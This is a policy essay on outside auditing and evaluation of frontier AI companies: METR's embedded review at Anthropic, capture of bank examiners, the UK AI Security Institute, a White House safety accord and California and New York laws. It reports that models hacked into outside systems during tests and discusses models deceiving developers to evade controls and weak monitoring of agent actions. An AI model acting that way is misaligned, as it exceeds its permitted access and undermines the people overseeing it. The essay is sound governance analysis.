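A simple example shows why hidden evidence can have such a large effect. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a company's monitoring is good. Internal files would contain an embarrassing example with a probability of 20% if the monitoring is good and 80% if it is poor. The company always cuts such examples from its public report, so the public report gives the reader no reason to change the estimate. A reviewer who finds one in the files should lower it to

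(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

If the reviewer is allowed to say publicly that the unpublished examples were worse than the public ones, a reader who trusts the reviewer can also move most of the way from 80% to 50%. Letting the reviewer describe the effect of a redaction can therefore be nearly as useful to the public as releasing the evidence, and it keeps the company's secrets.

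A second case concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said in its public report that AI made the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

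With access to the private report and much other internal data, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). Anthropic sets this threshold itself and had updated it since its previous report.

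The public could not check METR's judgement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, a serious concern for anyone worried about the pace of AI. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

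METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently. Anthropic already works with several evaluators and could check this by giving one of them the same files and asking it to repeat a sample of METR's judgements, much as engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

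### What happened to resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison supports the idea that outsiders can spend years among a company's staff, see its secrets and still do useful work. But bank examiners have powers that METR lacks. They have a legal right to see the bank's records, the bank cannot remove them, and their agencies can order the bank to change its conduct.

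Even with those powers, some examiners grew too close to the banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out what its supervisors had done wrong. His 2009 report said that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. Staff told him that supervisors avoided confrontation partly because they wanted bankers to keep giving them information. One said of a new posting, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Capture means that a reviewer comes to serve the interests of the organisation they review.

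METR's account of its four-company report describes a similar pressure, and METR depends on goodwill more than the examiners did because it cannot demand anything. Gyges also raises personal ties as a concern. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that many of these evaluators would have to step aside under the rules for accountants. The field is small enough that any competent evaluator is likely to have friends at a leading developer, so a strict ban could remove many of the best people. Publishing the ties and keeping evaluators with the closest ones off a given review would be more practical.

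The quantitative evidence on capture is mixed. A 2014 study of US bank regulators by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. If banks were rewarding leniency, more would be expected to leave when enforcement was lax. The pattern fits better with banks hiring people who understand complicated rules. This is evidence against capture through the promise of a later job, but it does not rule out the slower effect of friendship and shared assumptions.

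Repeated contact seems to affect what factory auditors report. In a 2016 study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' labour conditions, Short, Toffel and Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the audit team had audited the same factory before. The factories might have improved between visits, although the researchers adjusted for several differences between audits. Auditors also reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit.

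Rotation is the obvious remedy, but it can weaken oversight. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades by its chief investment office in 2012. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2014 that the New York Fed had noticed risks in that office years earlier but had not carried out the examinations its staff proposed. One reason was that a 2011 reorganisation had replaced much of the team, and the new examiners lacked their predecessors' knowledge.

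A better remedy may be to have two bodies take turns. US law requires federal and state supervisors to alternate in examining many state-chartered banks, which allowed Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues to compare them in 2014. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state supervisors did, a gap that neither group's ratings alone would have revealed. The researchers linked it to differences in resources and to state officials' concern for the local economy. If METR and another evaluator alternated at Anthropic, a consistent difference between their findings would be an early sign of capture, or at least of a disagreement worth explaining.

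OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which make it harder for an assessor to negotiate a job while writing a report. The short pilots also give assessors less time to form friendships at the company, but also less time to learn how it works.

The word "embedded" can mislead, because IEEE uses it for its least independent form of review. METR's team has a separate employer, separate funding and its own right to publish, so it is closer to IEEE's "integrated" form. The risk that reviewers adopt the developers' view of the problem is much the same in both.

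METR already shared some of that view with Anthropic. In 2023, under its earlier name ARC Evals, it described and promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Anthropic writes its risk reports under such a policy. METR may therefore be quicker to see where a report fails by its own standards than to question whether the policy is the right approach.

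### Six people for a whole company

In May 2012 the *New York Times* reported that about 40 examiners from the New York Fed and 70 from the OCC worked inside JPMorgan. They still missed the trades that caused the loss, because none sat in the chief investment office. METR has six people at Anthropic. A bank has far more employees than an AI company, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but six people cannot watch research, training, security and internal use at the same time. They have to choose where to look, and they can easily choose the areas where the company is most helpful.

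METR has many other commitments. Between 22 September and 5 November 2026, it published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of Anthropic's risk report and the separate assessment of research speed. One METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR has since agreed to work on OpenAI's largest training run, and it tentatively plans to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026.

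Money can buy more computing power, but it will not quickly end the shortage of qualified evaluators. Accenture's investment could help if the company trains new evaluators, but much less if it hires existing ones away from non-profits.

Relying on one evaluator creates other risks. A blind spot in METR's methods may falsely reassure both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR also has access to secrets of two direct competitors. In August 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Developers will cite incidents like these when they refuse access, so evaluators need security close to that of the companies they assess.

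### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It was one of the bodies that tested o3. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its size lets it cover more subjects than most non-profit evaluators. It can also consult intelligence and defence specialists, who have information about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators are not allowed to see.

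Public money makes the institute financially independent of developers, and its staff answer to ministers. But when the government founded the institute, it gave it no legal power to demand access to models. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading companies had not yet given it access to models before release, months after agreeing in principle to government testing. Access then improved, and later that year the institute and its US counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In their report on o1, they warned that they had worked with limited time and resources. METR gave a similar warning about its work on o3 a few months later.

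When the government founded the institute, it said the institute would not be a regulator and would not declare any system safe. The institute can tell a company or a minister that a model has a dangerous ability, but the company still decides whether to release it. This restraint is sensible while the science is young, because a government certificate based on a few weeks of testing could reassure the public too much. It also means a serious finding may have no effect unless someone else acts on it.

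A state evaluator has a conflict of interest of its own when its government wants the developers' business. In July 2025 the British government signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered investment in data centres, the use of AI in public services and closer cooperation with the institute. Officials who hope for a new data centre have some reason to withhold an unfavourable test result. A legal right of access would protect the institute from developers, but ministers could still suppress its findings unless it controlled its own publications.

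## The White House accord and state laws on frontier developers

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders assess their safety controls. Three of them had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, as Mascellino noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary. California and New York have passed binding laws for frontier developers, but neither state requires an outside audit.

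### Four commitments and their dates

The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the dates below, taken from Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

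| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
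| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This resembles the three lines of defence that many large companies use, with an outside auditor added. Its best feature is that the auditor's findings go to directors as well as the managers whose work is reviewed. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A board committee that received such warnings directly could at least have asked why nobody had acted on them.

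How much a committee can do varies by company. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he could replace the directors on any committee that oversaw him.

### What the accord leaves open

Each company chooses its own auditor. The accord calls for it to "partner with" one, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and the December statement uses the word "hire". Neither document specifies who pays, but a company that hires an auditor normally pays it, as Gujarat's factories did. The accord has no rules on what else the auditor may sell to the company, how long it may serve, or whether its staff may own shares in the company.

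US law partly addresses this problem for the financial auditors of listed companies. Since 2002, it has required a committee of independent directors, rather than management, to appoint the auditor and set its pay. The accord already provides for an independent board committee, so the signatories could give that committee the same job.

The accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps name the assessors who already work with them. If so, the third commitment may change little at those two companies. It probably requires bigger changes at Nvidia and SpaceX, neither of which appears in METR's four-company report.

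The auditor checks whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether they are good enough. If a company decides to check 1% of its AI agents' actions for signs of hacking and does so, the control is operating as intended, even if most break-ins go unnoticed. The flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX also did what its specification called for, but the design was unsafe.

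The December statement gives the auditor a broader job, which is "to monitor model safety" in the version that Reuters quoted, carried by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This seems to require testing the models, while an auditor could satisfy the first description by reading procedures and sampling records. The companies have not said which they mean, or whether auditors will have access to unreleased models, logs and staff.

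The minimum standards could settle some of this, but the White House calls them "internal" standards, and nobody outside the companies has to approve them. They are also due a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. That order could help if the auditor can criticise a draft of the standards. Otherwise, a company may negotiate the price and length of an audit before anyone knows what the auditor has to check.

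No company has to publish its auditor's findings or send them to the government. Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies' boards would independently review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). The accord's stated purpose includes giving customers and the public confidence, but they cannot tell whether a report is favorable or damning if the board does not release it.

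Auditors also have no set date by which they must finish, as Stan points out. A company could sign a contract on 31 December 2026, receive the first report in 2028 and still meet the deadline. The board committee may meet only a month after the auditor starts work, so directors will probably have to judge compliance from what the company's own staff tell them.

The duties do not increase with a model's risk. The same four layers apply to a slightly improved chatbot and to a model that could help someone design a pathogen. This has one advantage over the graded schemes in Canada and New South Wales, because a company cannot avoid an outside reviewer by giving its model a low risk score. But no rule sets a minimum depth for the audit, so the more dangerous model may get the same three-week review as the chatbot.

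### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Legislators then amended it to follow California's law more closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In both states, the main duties apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. It is hard to dispute whether a developer meets these thresholds, but neither measures danger directly. A small company with a specialised biology model would be exempt from these duties however much harm its model could do.

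| | White House accord | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Companies that signed | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | The same |
| Outside assessment | An auditor for every company | Disclosure of how the developer uses outsiders | Similar to California |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report to the state within 15 days | Report to the state within 72 hours |
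| Internal use of models | Not mentioned separately | Regular summaries of risk assessments to the state | Similar to California |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could probably comply by saying so. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Illinois will be stricter than California when its audit requirement begins in 2028.

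However, SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it writes, and the state's attorney general can sue if it does not. The fines are small for the largest developers, since a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A lawsuit could worry such a company more than the fine, because it would also bring bad publicity and might force the company to hand over documents.

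Both laws define a reportable incident narrowly. California's definition covers deaths or injuries caused by a stolen model or by loss of control over one. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's amended law largely follows this definition.

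Under California's law, a developer may not have to report that its model broke into another company's computers if no one was hurt and the model did not deceive the developer in the process. This kind of break-in led to the accord, which explicitly names the danger but does not require a company to tell anyone when it happens.

The state laws are stronger than the accord on internal use. SB 53 requires the framework to address the risks of models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries, but officials can ask about a model months before its release. The accord refers only to "training and deployment", and a company could read "deployment" to mean release to customers.

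SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting. These reports can reveal dangers that are missing from the company's records.

New York is creating an office for frontier developers within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The developers will share the cost of the office but will not choose its staff. This arrangement resembles the pooled levy that would separate AI auditors from the companies they review, although the office will mainly receive and assess disclosures rather than test models.

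### The bill blocked on the day of the signing

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to get the Senate to pass a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory, but a Republican objection stopped it. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that broader talks between the parties had also stalled, and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November elections. Two weeks earlier, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), negotiators had been working on a draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

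### The case for a voluntary scheme

With Congress deadlocked, the accord's supporters can fairly argue that the realistic alternative was no federal action. The accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing. SB 53 also took effect about three months after the governor signed it, but only after the veto of SB 1047 and most of another year in the legislature. The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

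Flexibility is also valuable while nobody has settled how to audit a frontier developer. A law written in 2026 could require tests that are useless for the models of 2027. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, which they can do much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But six competitors who write their own standards may adopt only what the least careful of them will accept, so outside evaluators and officials should also have a say.

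The accord could also prepare the way for legislation, since its text allows that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". At least one signatory, OpenAI, had already gone further in June 2026 by proposing a federal framework that would build on recent and pending state laws (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). A year of voluntary audits could show legislators what an audit costs, how much access it needs and which problems it finds, but they will learn very little if the companies keep the results private.

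### No penalty and no enforcer

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that met the companies in December. It has already obtained dates for commitments that had none, but the accord gives it no power to penalize a company that misses a date or hires a careless auditor.

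Companies often comply with voluntary schemes because they expect a stricter law if they don't. Trump weakened that threat on the day of the signing by promising that the government would not support calls for "guardrails" on AI. The signatories also disagreed about how much remained to be done. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu.

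A company that publicly misses a White House deadline will still have to explain itself to customers and investors. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against businesses that mislead consumers, so a signatory that advertised an audit it had never commissioned would risk legal action. Advertising a superficial audit would be much less risky.

In July 2023, seven AI companies made an earlier set of voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing of their models, and others joined later. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) scored 16 of these companies on their public disclosures about keeping these commitments. The average score was just over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Some may have done security work that they did not disclose, so the scores are better evidence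 about openness than about safety. But they suggest that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise when it has no duty to report on it.

The accord could reduce oversight if Congress used it to replace state law. Developers would then have to hire an auditor, but they might no longer have to report serious incidents or tell a state about risks from internal use. A federal law that combined the accord's auditor requirement with the states' reporting rules would be stronger than either, particularly if the board committee chose the auditor and the first report had a due date.
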